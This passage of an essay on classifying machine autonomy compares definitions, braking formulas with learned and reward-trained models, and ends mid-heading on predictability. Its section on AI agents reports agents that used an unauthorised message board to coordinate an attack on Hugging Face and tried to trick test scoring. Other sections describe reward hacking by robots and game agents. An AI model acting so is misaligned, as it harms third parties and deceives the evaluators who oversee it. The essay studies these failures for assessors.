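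In an extended abstract of *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Totschnig observes that, until recently, engineers could make machines independent of human guidance only by restricting the conditions in which they worked. Antsaklis writes that higher autonomy typically involves higher intelligence, and that designers may have to add AI methods to reach it. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) grades autonomy by the diversity of situations in which a system works correctly. Its example of a high degree is a car that completes its journey both on a clear motorway and in dense city traffic. Nearly all machines near the high end of this scale use learned models.

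The goal test and the specification test tend to agree about thermostats and robotaxis. They disagree about an autopilot, which handles a lot of uncertainty with written equations, and about a small network that reads one dial under constant light and so handles hardly any. When they disagree, the assessor has learned two separate facts about the machine and should record both.

### Sifakis's five functions

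Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, shares Antsaklis's dislike of defining autonomy by the techniques a system uses. In *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization* (2018), he complains that the technical debate about autonomous vehicles deals almost exclusively with AI and learning and ignores many equally important design problems. He thinks machine learning is essential for autonomy but meets only a small part of an autonomous system's needs.

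He defines autonomy by five functions that a machine may perform instead of a person. Perception turns ambiguous sensor data into relevant information. What he calls reflection builds and updates a model of the surroundings. Goal management chooses which goals to pursue in the current situation, and planning works out how to reach them. Self-adaptation adjusts all of this over time through learning and reasoning. An autonomous system performs at least one of the five functions, and a fully autonomous one performs them all. The warehouse robot might perceive, model and plan for itself while the dispatcher manages its goals.

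The thermostat performs none of these functions. Its readings need no interpretation, its goals are fixed, and its controller is a two-position switch designed in advance. Sifakis therefore calls it automated but not autonomous, whereas Antsaklis would only have given it a low autonomy score.

His account of planning shows what "worked out beforehand" means. A machine's possible situations form a network, connected by actions. The machine can trigger some of these actions, such as turning left, while others are outside its control, such as a worker stepping out from behind a shelf. A planning program searches for a part of the network that contains no collisions, that no outside event can force the machine to leave, and in which the right choices eventually lead to table four. If the network is small enough, engineers can run the search in advance and install the complete answer as a controller.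 Otherwise, the machine has to plan a limited number of steps ahead while it is running.

A chess-playing robot has to compute its moves during the game, because nobody can compute a response to every position in advance. Sifakis counts it as autonomous even if it has learned nothing. An airport shuttle usually relies on a controller fixed in advance to keep it safe, while other software computes commands during the journey to adapt to the number of passengers and improve their comfort. An assessor could reasonably call its safety function automated and its comfort function autonomous.

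One function out of five is a low threshold, however. A cruise control that estimates the road's slope from how hard the engine is working also keeps a small model of its surroundings up to date. If that counts as reflection, much ordinary control software is autonomous. The five functions are more useful as a checklist of which decisions the machine has taken over than for sorting machines into two groups.

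Goal management and self-adaptation also raise the question of whether a system can change its own goals, which Antsaklis's lists don't address. In Sifakis's design, the machine can add or remove a goal during operation in response to an exceptional event or a request from another machine. *Autonomics* (2019), which uses the same five functions, also includes adjusting the system's goals over time. The international standard for AI terminology defines autonomy entirely by a system's ability to change its own goal or intended domain of use.

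### ISO/IEC's definition

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines a system as autonomous if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" and can do so "without external intervention, control or oversight". A system that merely functions without human intervention under specified conditions is automated.

Very few products come close to choosing their own goals. The warehouse robot would qualify only if it could decide, for example, to stop carrying pallets and guard the building instead. A robotaxi doesn't qualify either, even if its driving is learned, because the passenger chooses the destination and the operator chooses the district. ISO/IEC defines even an AI agent as an "automated" entity, and it defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for human-defined objectives.

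Manufacturers have little reason to build a machine that would qualify as autonomous. They test a machine for its intended use, and the results are much less useful if it can choose a different one. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (2016) argues that industry has no interest in products that can escape their operators' control, so "automated" is the correct word for what it builds. This is an argument, not a survey of products, but the driving levels discussed earlier are consistent with it, since even a Level 5 car goes where its user chooses.

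The expert forum's "given goal" conflicts with the ISO/IEC definition. A system that replaces its given goal with another fails by the forum's standard, but ISO/IEC calls a system autonomous only if it is able to do this. Antsaklis and Murphy agree with the forum, since both describe a machine that pursues a specific goal somebody has set. One document can therefore call a robotaxi autonomous and another call it automated, even when their writers agree on what the car does.

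ISO/IEC's definition concerns the absence of oversight over a change of goal or domain, and a driverless metro makes no such change. The definition is also easy to mistake for the human-control test because it ends with the words "control or oversight". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), for instance, quotes it as an example of defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight. The standard's opposite term is "heteronomous", for a system that operates under external constraint. A draft companion document, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), describes heteronomous systems as ranging from direct control to no external control, so an unsupervised machine can be heteronomous.

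The forthcoming amendment to the terminology standard probably won't settle these questions, because DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), mentions only new terms for generative AI.

The word "goal" in ISO/IEC's definition can sensibly be read as the purpose people intended the system to serve. Systems may also set other goals while serving that purpose. The chess robot picks intermediate goals all the time, such as winning a pawn. The warehouse robot may interrupt a delivery to recharge, but its purpose is still to make the delivery. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a design that monitors its own operating conditions and generates "meta-goals" to keep itself intact. If every such goal counted, chess programs would meet the strictest definition in use.

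### Giving oneself a law

Philosophers have long used "autonomy" in a similarly demanding way, close to the word's Greek roots. According to Totschnig, researchers in AI and robotics usually mean that a machine operates without human guidance, and they assume that it has a fixed goal against which its actions can be judged. He finds this notion oddly weak compared with that of philosophers, who usually mean the capacity to "give oneself the law", that is, to decide one's own goal or principle of action.

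Kant illustrated the difference with a turnspit, a kitchen device that rotates a roast by itself once wound up. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* recounts his argument that if our will moved from one idea to the next like a mechanism, we would have no more than "the freedom of a turnspit". Yet the turnspit does quite well on the human-control test, because it runs without human help.

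Of the engineering definitions discussed here, ISO/IEC's is the closest to the philosophical sense, but it is still weaker. If a memory fault replaces a robot's stored destination with another, the robot's goal has changed, but nobody would say that the robot had given itself a law. To do that, it would have to change the goal through its own judgement. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, summarises his view that an intelligent system would change its goals based on a complex understanding of them and guided by its values. It also warns that the fixed quantity a program maximises, which computer scientists often call its goal, is not the same as a goal in the more abstract sense.

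Writers on AI easily conflate the two meanings. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) describes autonomy in philosophy as the ability to decide one's goal, and says that autonomy in AI "hence" involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, as the turnspit shows. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) had already reported a distinction between generating one's own goals and being independent of others.

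When applied to people, "autonomy" also implies a moral claim that others ought to respect a person's decisions. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, separate this normative use from the descriptive one in engineering. *Autonomy*, on Murphy's companion website Robotics Through Science Fiction, calls the first political autonomy and the second computational autonomy. Describing a robot as autonomous on a data sheet does not imply that it is entitled to refuse an order.

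### AI agents that left their assigned scope

Most machines are clearly not autonomous under ISO/IEC's definition. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, are harder to classify, and an incident in July 2026 gave the question practical importance. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined how agents run by OpenAI had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings describes sustained efforts to trick the scoring of the test the agents had been set.

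If that is right, the incident is poor evidence of a changed goal. The agents were still trying to get a good result on the test people had given them, but they used a method nobody had foreseen. Similarly, a warehouse robot told only to deliver as fast as possible may unexpectedly cut through an emergency exit and still arrive at table four. If it instead stopped delivering and began to map the building for no purpose connected with its orders, that would suggest a new goal.

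Even if OpenAI wanted an honest measurement of what the agents could do, the agents could abandon that aim only if they had it to begin with. If training and instructions had given them the aim of scoring well, people had failed to specify what they wanted, and the agents did not replace the goal they were given. Murphy's term "functional failure" fits this case better than ISO/IEC's "autonomy".

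The other half of ISO/IEC's definition is less clear-cut. A system qualifies if it modifies its intended domain, even if its goal stays the same, and the agents did act outside the domain that people intended for them. But a system can leave its domain without modifying it, as a car does when it skids into a field. Agents that work outside their domain for days are a stronger case, but the entry for "autonomy" has no note on where modifying begins. The stricter reading, that acting outside the domain is not enough to modify it, seems better, because otherwise any machine that strayed for long enough would count as autonomous because it malfunctioned.

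The question hardly arises under the definitions now common for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. This is the human-control test again, and agents that work for days without anyone directing them pass it easily.

An assessor who suspects that a system has changed its goal can ask what would make the behaviour stop. If a delivery robot stops using the emergency exit once its order is cancelled or speed no longer matters, it was using the exit as a means of delivering quickly. If it keeps going there with nothing to deliver, a new goal is more likely, although a fault or a habit from training could produce the same behaviour.

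## Finding out whether written rules or a learned model decide

An assessor can usually establish who supervises a machine and what goal it pursues without looking at its software. But the specification test concerns what happens inside the software. Two robots may brake at the same moments in every aisle even though one follows written rules and the other uses a learned model.

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish the agent function from the agent program. The agent function is the complete mapping from whatever a machine has sensed so far to what it does next. An observer could in principle write it down as a table by trying every possible input. The agent program is the software that produces this mapping, and quite different programs can produce the same one. The specification test is about the program, so watching the robot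 won't show whether written rules or a learned model decide what it does.

### Braking by formula

Suppose a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in the robot's path, and the software treats every object as a person. This saves the engineers from having to describe what a person looks like, at the cost of some stops for cardboard boxes. The robot brakes when the distance falls below

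d = v · t + v² / (2a) + m

where v is the robot's speed, t the time between the measurement and the moment the brakes take hold, a the rate at which the robot then slows down, and m a safety margin. The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to slow down, and the second is its braking distance. With invented values of 2 metres per second for v, 0.3 seconds for t, 1.5 metres per second squared for a and half a metre for m, d is 0.6 + 1.33 + 0.5, or about 2.4 metres.

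Each term represents a cause, so an engineer can see what to adjust when conditions change. If a mechanic fits slower brakes, t goes up. If the robot has to travel at 3 metres per second, the braking distance grows with the square of the speed and d rises to 4.4 metres. On a wet floor, where the tyres grip less and a is perhaps 1.0, d is 3.1 metres.

Engineers can still get this wrong. If they forget about wet floors and leave *a* at 1.5, the robot will start braking 2.4 metres from a person but need 2.6 metres to stop. If the person is standing still, the robot will hit them at about 0.6 metres per second. But anyone who has the formula can calculate this at a desk before it happens, and engineers can fix it by changing *a*.

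A reader can also see that the formula has no term for the person's own movement. The robot needs about 1.6 seconds to stop, and somebody walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 2.5 metres in that time.

### Braking by training

In the other version, a neural network receives the camera image and the scanner data and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely it is that "brake" is the right answer. Engineers collect a large number N of recorded moments from the warehouse, and people label each one "brake" (y = 1) or "go" (y = 0). An algorithm then looks for values of the network's parameters, together written θ, that make the following quantity small:

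L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ [ yᵢ · ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

This is the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs match the labels. The sum runs over all recordings, and pᵢ is the output for recording i. Only one of the two terms counts for any recording, because the other is multiplied by zero. If the label is "brake", the recording adds about 0.1 to the sum when the network outputs 0.9 and about 2.3 when it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. After training, the engineers choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the robot brakes.

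People precisely specified the recordings, the labels, the loss and the threshold. They can also set priorities by changing the loss. The loss above penalises a missed person no more than a needless stop, and multiplying its first term by 20 would change that. But none of these choices specifies how far from a person the robot will brake. The engineers specified the behaviour indirectly, and the algorithm found a mapping from images to braking that fits their examples.

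No identifiable parameter in θ represents the floor's grip. The network may have learned something related, such as how light reflects from a wet surface, but this would depend on thousands of parameters at once, so nobody can find a single one to correct from 1.5 to 1.0.

If the recordings include no wet floors, the gap is more serious than a wrong value. L adds up errors only on the recordings, so it stays the same whatever the network does on a wet floor. Of two networks with the same loss, one might brake earlier when the floor is shiny and the other might treat the reflection as open space. The engineers specified the wrong behaviour for wet floors in the formula, but nobody has specified any for the network.

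Whether written rules or a learned model decide affects what counts as a defect. According to Adler's article for Fraunhofer IESE, a defect in a programmed system is a deviation from behaviour that people clearly prescribed. In an autonomous system, a defect is a decision that turns out to be wrong or unwanted, and there may be no written rule to check it against.

The engineers can repair the network by recording wet floors, labelling the recordings with an earlier braking point, and training it again. Because retraining may shift any parameter, they then have to repeat the dry-floor tests too. Somebody also has to decide at what distance the label on a wet floor changes from "go" to "brake", and it is sensible to use the formula for that.

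### Braking for a reward

Trial-and-error training needs no labels. The robot receives points at each step of a simulated run, and an algorithm adjusts θ to make the expected total as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

Here r₁ to r_T are the points for each of the T steps in one run, and E means the average over many runs. Suppose the engineers award 20 points for a delivery, deduct 1 for every second it takes, and deduct 5 if the robot touches a person. If somebody then stands in the aisle for eight seconds, waiting loses 8 points and pushing past loses 5, so a perfectly trained robot pushes past. Nobody wrote a rule allowing this behavior, which follows from three numbers that each look reasonable alone.

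Researchers call this reward hacking. The robot scores well on the reward people wrote but poorly on the one they meant. The wet floor is a different problem, because even if the loss were exactly right, the recordings would not determine the robot's behaviour. It is closer to goal misgeneralisation, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as pursuing goals after deployment that conflict with those in the training objective.

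It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the reward is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching paper, gives an example in which a simulated agent moves through a world with pits. When falling into a pit earned 20 points, heading for the nearest one was the agent's best choice, and it learned to do so in all ten training runs. It also went for the pits when the reward was only 5 points, although falling in becomes the best choice only above about 7.8. The fault in that case lay in the training, which had settled on a convenient shortcut. The paper reports that this was first mistaken for reward hacking. An engineer would have to correct the reward in the first case and improve the training in the second, and telling the two apart requires the reward function and a calculation.

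### From Samuel to the German forum

In the IBM Journal of July 1959, Arthur Samuel noted that programmers had to specify how to solve a problem "in minute and exact detail", which was slow and expensive. He expected that computers able to learn from experience would eventually "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". The German expert forum's criterion uses almost the same words, but Samuel was concerned with the cost of programming and didn't mention autonomy.

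Samuel's own program played checkers. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces. Samuel gave it a list of features he thought might matter, and the program worked out the right weights by playing. According to the article, such a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to play better than the person who wrote it.

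Samuel set the sign of the most important feature in the sum himself, so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. He observed that the program would try to give its pieces away if the sign were reversed, and learning would only make it better at that. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. The robot that pushes past people has the same problem, and more training would not fix it.

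Russell and Norvig say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it learns from its own perceptions. Their example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. They don't ask for complete autonomy from the start, because a machine with no built-in knowledge would have to begin by acting at random.

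The beetle complicates the idea that a learned system is an autonomous one. Nobody wrote rules for it. Evolution shaped its behaviour by trial and error, which is more like training than programming, yet Russell and Norvig count the result as built-in knowledge. A network that engineers train in the factory and then leave unchanged is much like the beetle. Adler would call the network autonomous because people told it only indirectly what to do. On Russell and Norvig's account, whether it is autonomous depends on whether training before delivery counts as the machine's own experience.

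Other writers draw the line much as Adler does. Bächle, in *The age of machine autonomy?*, contrasts automated systems, which follow detailed recipes made by people, with autonomous ones, which extract patterns from data. Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, describe automation as a process that follows rules fixed in advance, with the aircraft autopilot as an example. They call a system autonomous only if nobody has defined, or could define, explicit rules for every goal and situation.

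The second half of that requirement is too strict for an assessor. In a tidy warehouse, the robot may need only the braking formula and a laser scanner. If a manufacturer trains a network for the job anyway, its engineers could have written rules but didn't. The assessor should classify the function by what the engineers did, because that determines what there is to inspect.

Kagermann compared three ways of building a system in his 2017 slides.

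| | Conventional program | Knowledge-based system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people supply** | Algorithms and rules of thumb, as code | Facts, rules and models | Training and test data |
| **Bottleneck** | The programmer | The knowledge base | The training data |
| **Effort to develop** | High | High | Low |
| **Effort to change** | High | High upkeep | Low |
| **Ability to explain its results** | Low | Good | Poor |

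The middle column includes the planning programs that the forum listed among its building blocks. In the specification test, they belong with written rules because people write the description of the world that the programs use.

A conventional program can meet the specification test despite its low mark in the bottom row. It gets that mark because it only outputs its result, whereas a knowledge-based system can also list the facts and rules it used. The braking formula doesn't output reasons either, but an engineer can explain its result from the source code, which is what the test requires.

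The slides' low estimate of the development effort for learning systems is optimistic for a safety function. They also list the work of labelling data, robustness to slight changes in the data and guaranteed confidence levels among the unsolved problems.

### Learning before and after release

Most of the process described so far happens in the manufacturer's offices. Once the engineers stop adjusting θ and copy it into the robot, the "learned" network is no longer learning. It is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, just as the formula does.

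Kagermann distinguished learning systems from self-learning systems. A learning system gains its knowledge through training, and its developers test it before it goes into service. A self-learning system keeps extending its knowledge during operation.

He described how the first arrangement works for cars. The developers test the network against a central catalogue of scenarios, and approval applies to a type of vehicle. Every car of that type carries an identical network. The manufacturer keeps improving the training material and periodically retrains and retests the network.

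In the second arrangement, each car updates its own knowledge on the road, so the cars can become different from one another. In 2017 he did not yet recommend this for safety-critical functions. His slides don't explain why, but one good reason is that test results apply only to the network the engineers tested. If a car's parameters change overnight, the previous day's braking tests were done on a different network, and the same tests on a second car are even weaker evidence of how the first will brake.

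The specification test classifies both kinds of network as learned, so its result doesn't show which kind a robot has. The assessor should also record whether anything in the robot can change the parameters θ after release. The manufacturer can demonstrate this, for instance by comparing a checksum of the parameters in a robot that has been in service for a month with the checksum from the release.

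Some arrangements fall in between. A robot may send recordings of difficult moments to the manufacturer, who adds them to the training data and distributes a new network three months later. Each robot still has a fixed network between updates, but the fleet as a whole learns from operation. This is acceptable as long as every update goes through the same tests as the original before anyone installs it.

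### Rules without causes and causes without rules

Adler's definition of "automated" requires that people programmed the behaviour and that they had captured the causal relationships behind it. The braking formula meets both conditions, but a lot of ordinary engineering meets only one.

One example is the controller that regulates the robot's motor current while it slows down. In a common design, it multiplies the difference between desired and actual speed by one number and the accumulated difference by another, then adds the results. Engineers find the two numbers by driving the robot around a test track and adjusting them until it slows down without jerking. They write both lines of the code by hand, but possibly nobody can derive the numbers from the robot's mass or its tyres. A rule copied from an older robot, such as "brake at 2.4 metres because the last robot did", is also written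 by people but doesn't explain why that distance works.

Engineers would normally find the value of *a* in the braking formula by making, say, 50 test stops and choosing the value that fits the measurements best. This uses data to minimise an error, as training does. If any number set by data made a function "learned", the formula would be a learned model with a single parameter.

The braking deceleration *a* in a written stopping rule has a meaning of its own. A technician can test it with a tape measure and a stopwatch and find that the rule's value is too high for a wet floor. Nobody can do that with one parameter of a large network. The weights in Samuel's checkers program are between the two. Each belongs to a feature that a player would recognise, but the right weight can be found only by playing games.

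A trained model can also capture a causal relationship that nobody wrote into it. If engineers train a network on simulated stops on many different floors and give it a measurement of the grip, its braking points may follow the formula closely throughout that range. Other software, which searches for equations that fit a set of measurements, could well return v²/(2a). An engineer who recognises that term, checks it and puts it into the robot has a rule as good as one she wrote herself. The same applies to code that a language model drafted, provided somebody has read and understood it. Otherwise, the robot runs on readable rules that no person planned.

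A better criterion is therefore what someone would have to change to get a particular different behaviour, such as braking 70 centimetres earlier on wet floors, rather than who first wrote a rule down. If they would change a named quantity or a line of code, and could work out the effect beforehand, written rules determine the behaviour. If they would have to change the examples, labels or reward, retrain the model and measure the result, a learned model determines it.

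By this criterion, the formula with its fitted value of a is written, and a network that happens to reproduce the formula is learned. The hand-tuned controller is still hard to classify, because its engineers change a named number but find out the effect by trying it. It is best to classify it as written and note in the file that its settings come from trials and hold only for the loads and floors those trials covered.

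### A robot arm that opened the wrong drawer

When people specify behaviour through a reward, good results in training may be misleading. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *CriticHack* with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the drawer above it was already partly open. A neural network with about 252 million parameters controlled the arm. The researchers first trained the network without any reward, then improved it by trial and error in a simulator.

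The reward came from a second network, Robometer, which takes eight camera images and the instruction and outputs the probability that the robot has succeeded. The stated objective was therefore a high Robometer score, while the intended objective was an open middle drawer.

Training achieved the stated objective, and the average score rose. The arm also opened the middle drawer more often, in about 27 per cent of simulated attempts, up from 17. But the share of attempts in which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by about as much, from 14 to 25 per cent. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open. Those copies improved at least as much, with no clear increase in how often they opened the wrong drawer.

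They then ran the trained networks on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each row of the table.

| What the training rewarded | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting point) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Middle drawer open in the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score after a correction | 18.3% | 10.8% |

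The cause was the way Robometer scored failures. Most failed attempts achieved very little and scored low, so the starting attempts averaged only 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. This kind of training makes an outcome more frequent if it scores above the attempts it can replace. Both outcomes scored about 0.3 above the average, so both became more common, replacing attempts that achieved nothing. Wrong-drawer attempts could therefore become more common without scoring higher than successes.

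Two standard checks missed the problem. Engineers check that the reward separates successes from failures, and Robometer did this well, scoring a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure dropped to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Engineers also check that the success rate rises during training, and it did.

Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. The untrained robot makes a few hundred attempts, and someone sorts the failures by type and compares each type's average score with that of the attempts it competes with. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The correction in the last row works in a simulator, where the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place. Robometer then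 scores the resulting images, so moving the wrong drawer adds nothing to the score.

This is a preprint about two tasks, and on the drawer task the arm failed most of the time whatever the researchers rewarded. On the real arm, the two main training methods differed by 14 percentage points in how often the arm chose the wrong drawer, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 25 points. The explanation is more convincing than the exact numbers, because the researchers used it to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong in a second task, stacking cubes. In that arrangement, the share of attempts in which the arm stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent, while in the other two it fell to zero.

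Often the problem is easier to notice than in the drawer experiment, where the success rate rose along with the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, describes an AI agent whose reward was a weighted sum of five components. After about 1,300 training steps, the reward was still rising but the accuracy of the answers had begun to fall. The agent could collect points for good habits, such as avoiding redundant steps, even when its answers were wrong. Anyone who plotted accuracy next to the reward would have seen the two lines diverge.

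In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising results from AI research, including a well-known one from 2016 about a boat-racing game. The software received points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire, but scoring on average 20 per cent more than human players. Dharna, Lu and colleagues point out that the reward alone would not have revealed the problem, because the trick depended on where the targets were and on their reappearing. An assessor therefore needs a description of the simulator as well as the reward.

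A reward may also affect behaviour outside the conditions in which people apply it. OpenAI found that the reward it used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but two thirds of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the company's explanation that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that learned behaviour stays within the condition that produced it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward and filtered the training data.

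A written rule that begins "in the loading bay" has no effect in the aisles, but learned behavior can spread from one place to another. If engineers reward a robot for driving close to people in the loading bay, where the staff expect it, they have to test whether it now drives close to people in the aisles too.

### What to ask the manufacturer for

The data sheet is a poor guide to whether written rules or a learned model decide, since "AI-powered" may refer to the route planner while the brake triggers at a fixed distance. The assessor should first ask for a diagram that follows the signal from the sensors to the brake, and find out whether people wrote or trained each step. Often a system has both kinds of step, for example when a network recognises the person and a formula sets the distance, and such designs need their own classification. The documents to request for each step depend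 on whether it was written or trained.

| | If people wrote the step | If engineers trained the step |
|---|---|---|
| **What it should do** | The rule or equation, with a reason for each term | The loss or reward with all its weights, and a statement of what it is meant to achieve |
| **Where the numbers come from** | Test reports for measured values, records of any tuning by trial | The origin of the data, the instructions given to the people who labelled it, a description of any simulator |
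| **Where it applies** | Assumptions, such as a dry floor and a person standing still | Conditions that the data covers, and known gaps |
| **What is in the robot** | Version of the source code | Version and checksum of the parameters, and the threshold |
| **What may change** | Who may alter a value, and who reviews it | Whether the robot learns in operation, who approves retraining, which tests follow |
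| **Whether it works** | Calculations and tests at the limits of the assumptions | Results that do not rely on the reward, listed by type of failure |

The last entry on the right would have exposed the wrong drawers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on trial-and-error training, likewise recommends logging the real measures of a task separately from the reward. For the warehouse robot, these would include contacts with people, near misses, needless stops and late deliveries, each counted independently of the reward function. The safety argument is the place to decide how much of this evidence is enough.

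The list of gaps may be incomplete, because engineers can only name the conditions they have thought of. The assessor can look for others by working through the terms of the braking formula, even if the robot doesn't use it. Each term is something that affects stopping, which suggests asking for recordings at different speeds, with worn brakes and on floors with poor grip. If the manufacturer has no recordings from a wet floor, the file should state that nobody has specified how the robot brakes there.

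Some manufacturers buy a trained network from a supplier and have no access to the training records. The assessor can still complete the specification test, because the network is clearly a learned model, but cannot find out what its developers were trying to make it do.

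## Testing how far the behaviour can be predicted

A robot's braking may still be predictable when a trained network triggers it. Adler comes close to denying this with his programme's criterion, which calls a system automated if people know for sure how it will behave and autonomous if they are unsure. In his article for Fraunhofer IESE, he adds that autonomy goes with a feeling that the system is smart, because people no longer directly understand how it works. He argues that people who don't understand a system have partly lost control of it, and that this fits the everyday use of "autonomous" to mean "uncontrolled".

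"Control" has a different meaning in that last step than in the human-control test, since a driver can supervise a lane-keeping network without being able to predict its next steering movement. The predictability test therefore needs its own definition of knowing for sure.

### Three meanings of "knowing for sure"

The phrase may mean only that the same input always produces the same output. A trained network whose parameters no longer change meets this condition, just as the braking formula does. If Adler meant only this, almost every network in a finished product would count as automated, and some written programs would count as autonomous. For example, two robots that meet in a narrow aisle may each wait a random time so that they don't both set off at once. The engineers understand this program completely but can't predict which robot will go first.

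Even a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which the software does its sums. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers of a contest for network-checking tools had to prescribe the exact version of the software that runs the networks. Otherwise, an input very close to a decision boundary might fall on different sides of it in different versions. For the robot, this matters only when the network's output is almost exactly at the braking threshold.

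"Knowing for sure" may also mean being able to work out the output beforehand. Anyone with a copy of the network can do this trivially by running it on the same image, but that is closer to watching the machine than to predicting what it will do. With the braking formula, an engineer can predict that a robot travelling at 2 metres per second will brake about 2.4 metres from an obstacle, whatever the obstacle looks like. Adler's criterion refers to a "specific situation", such as a person crouching behind a crate, but countless different camera images fit that description, and running the network on one of them doesn't establish what it will do with another.

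In the strictest sense, a system is predictable if somebody has checked its output for every possible input, either by trying them all or by proving something about all of them. Trying them all is possible less often than you might expect.

### Counting the inputs

Suppose a packing line's controller has 40 on/off inputs from light barriers, door contacts and emergency buttons. These inputs can form 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million combinations a second would need roughly 13 days to test them all, which is practical for a safety function.

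Each additional input doubles the test time. With 50 inputs the test takes about 36 years, and with 60 more than 36,000. Memory has the same effect. If a controller with 40 inputs also stores ten on/off values, such as whether somebody has opened a door since the last reset, its output depends on 50 values. Many ordinary written controllers are therefore too large to test exhaustively.

Engineers avoid testing every combination of inputs by reading the program. If the code for stopping the conveyor uses only eight of the on/off inputs, 256 combinations cover that decision completely. Engineers also need a requirement, such as "the motor never runs while a door is open", to tell which outputs are right.

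A camera image is much worse. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and with 8 bits each number can take 256 values. The number of possible images is

256^150,528

which has 362,508 digits when written out. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise that no camera would record, but nobody can list the remaining ones either.

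This count doesn't depend on whether a system is learned, although it is often used to argue that learned systems are unpredictable. A hand-written program that averages the brightness of the image and switches on a lamp below a certain value has the same number of possible inputs, yet anyone who reads it can say what it will do with all of them. The number of inputs rules out testing every one, but whether there is another way to check the behaviour depends on the program.

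### Written software that surprised its owners

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about ten per cent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program written by people, spent 45 minutes making trades that nobody had asked for. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an old routine called Power Peg caused the trades.

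The router broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Power Peg had once done part of this work, and a counter stopped it when the venues had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the routine in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote a new function to replace the routine and reused the on/off flag that had activated Power Peg. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight's procedures did not require a second person to check the work.

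When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. It lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

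The code on the eighth server determined what the router did with those orders, so a programmer who knew which code was there could have predicted the result. Nobody did, because nobody at Knight realised that this server was different. Exhaustive testing of any of the other seven servers would not have revealed the fault.

Knight's staff may well have felt sure how the router would behave, so Adler's criterion has to require knowledge and not just confidence. But by that standard, the router became autonomous that morning because a technician forgot to copy a file. Calling it an automated system with a defect is more sensible, and Adler's specification criterion gives the same result. His article suggests a weaker requirement that fits the case better. He writes that the argument for an automated system's dependability rests mainly on being able to trace its behaviour in detail, including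 its defects. The SEC could trace the router's behaviour after the event, down to the moved counter and the reused flag.

### A learned component that engineers checked by proof

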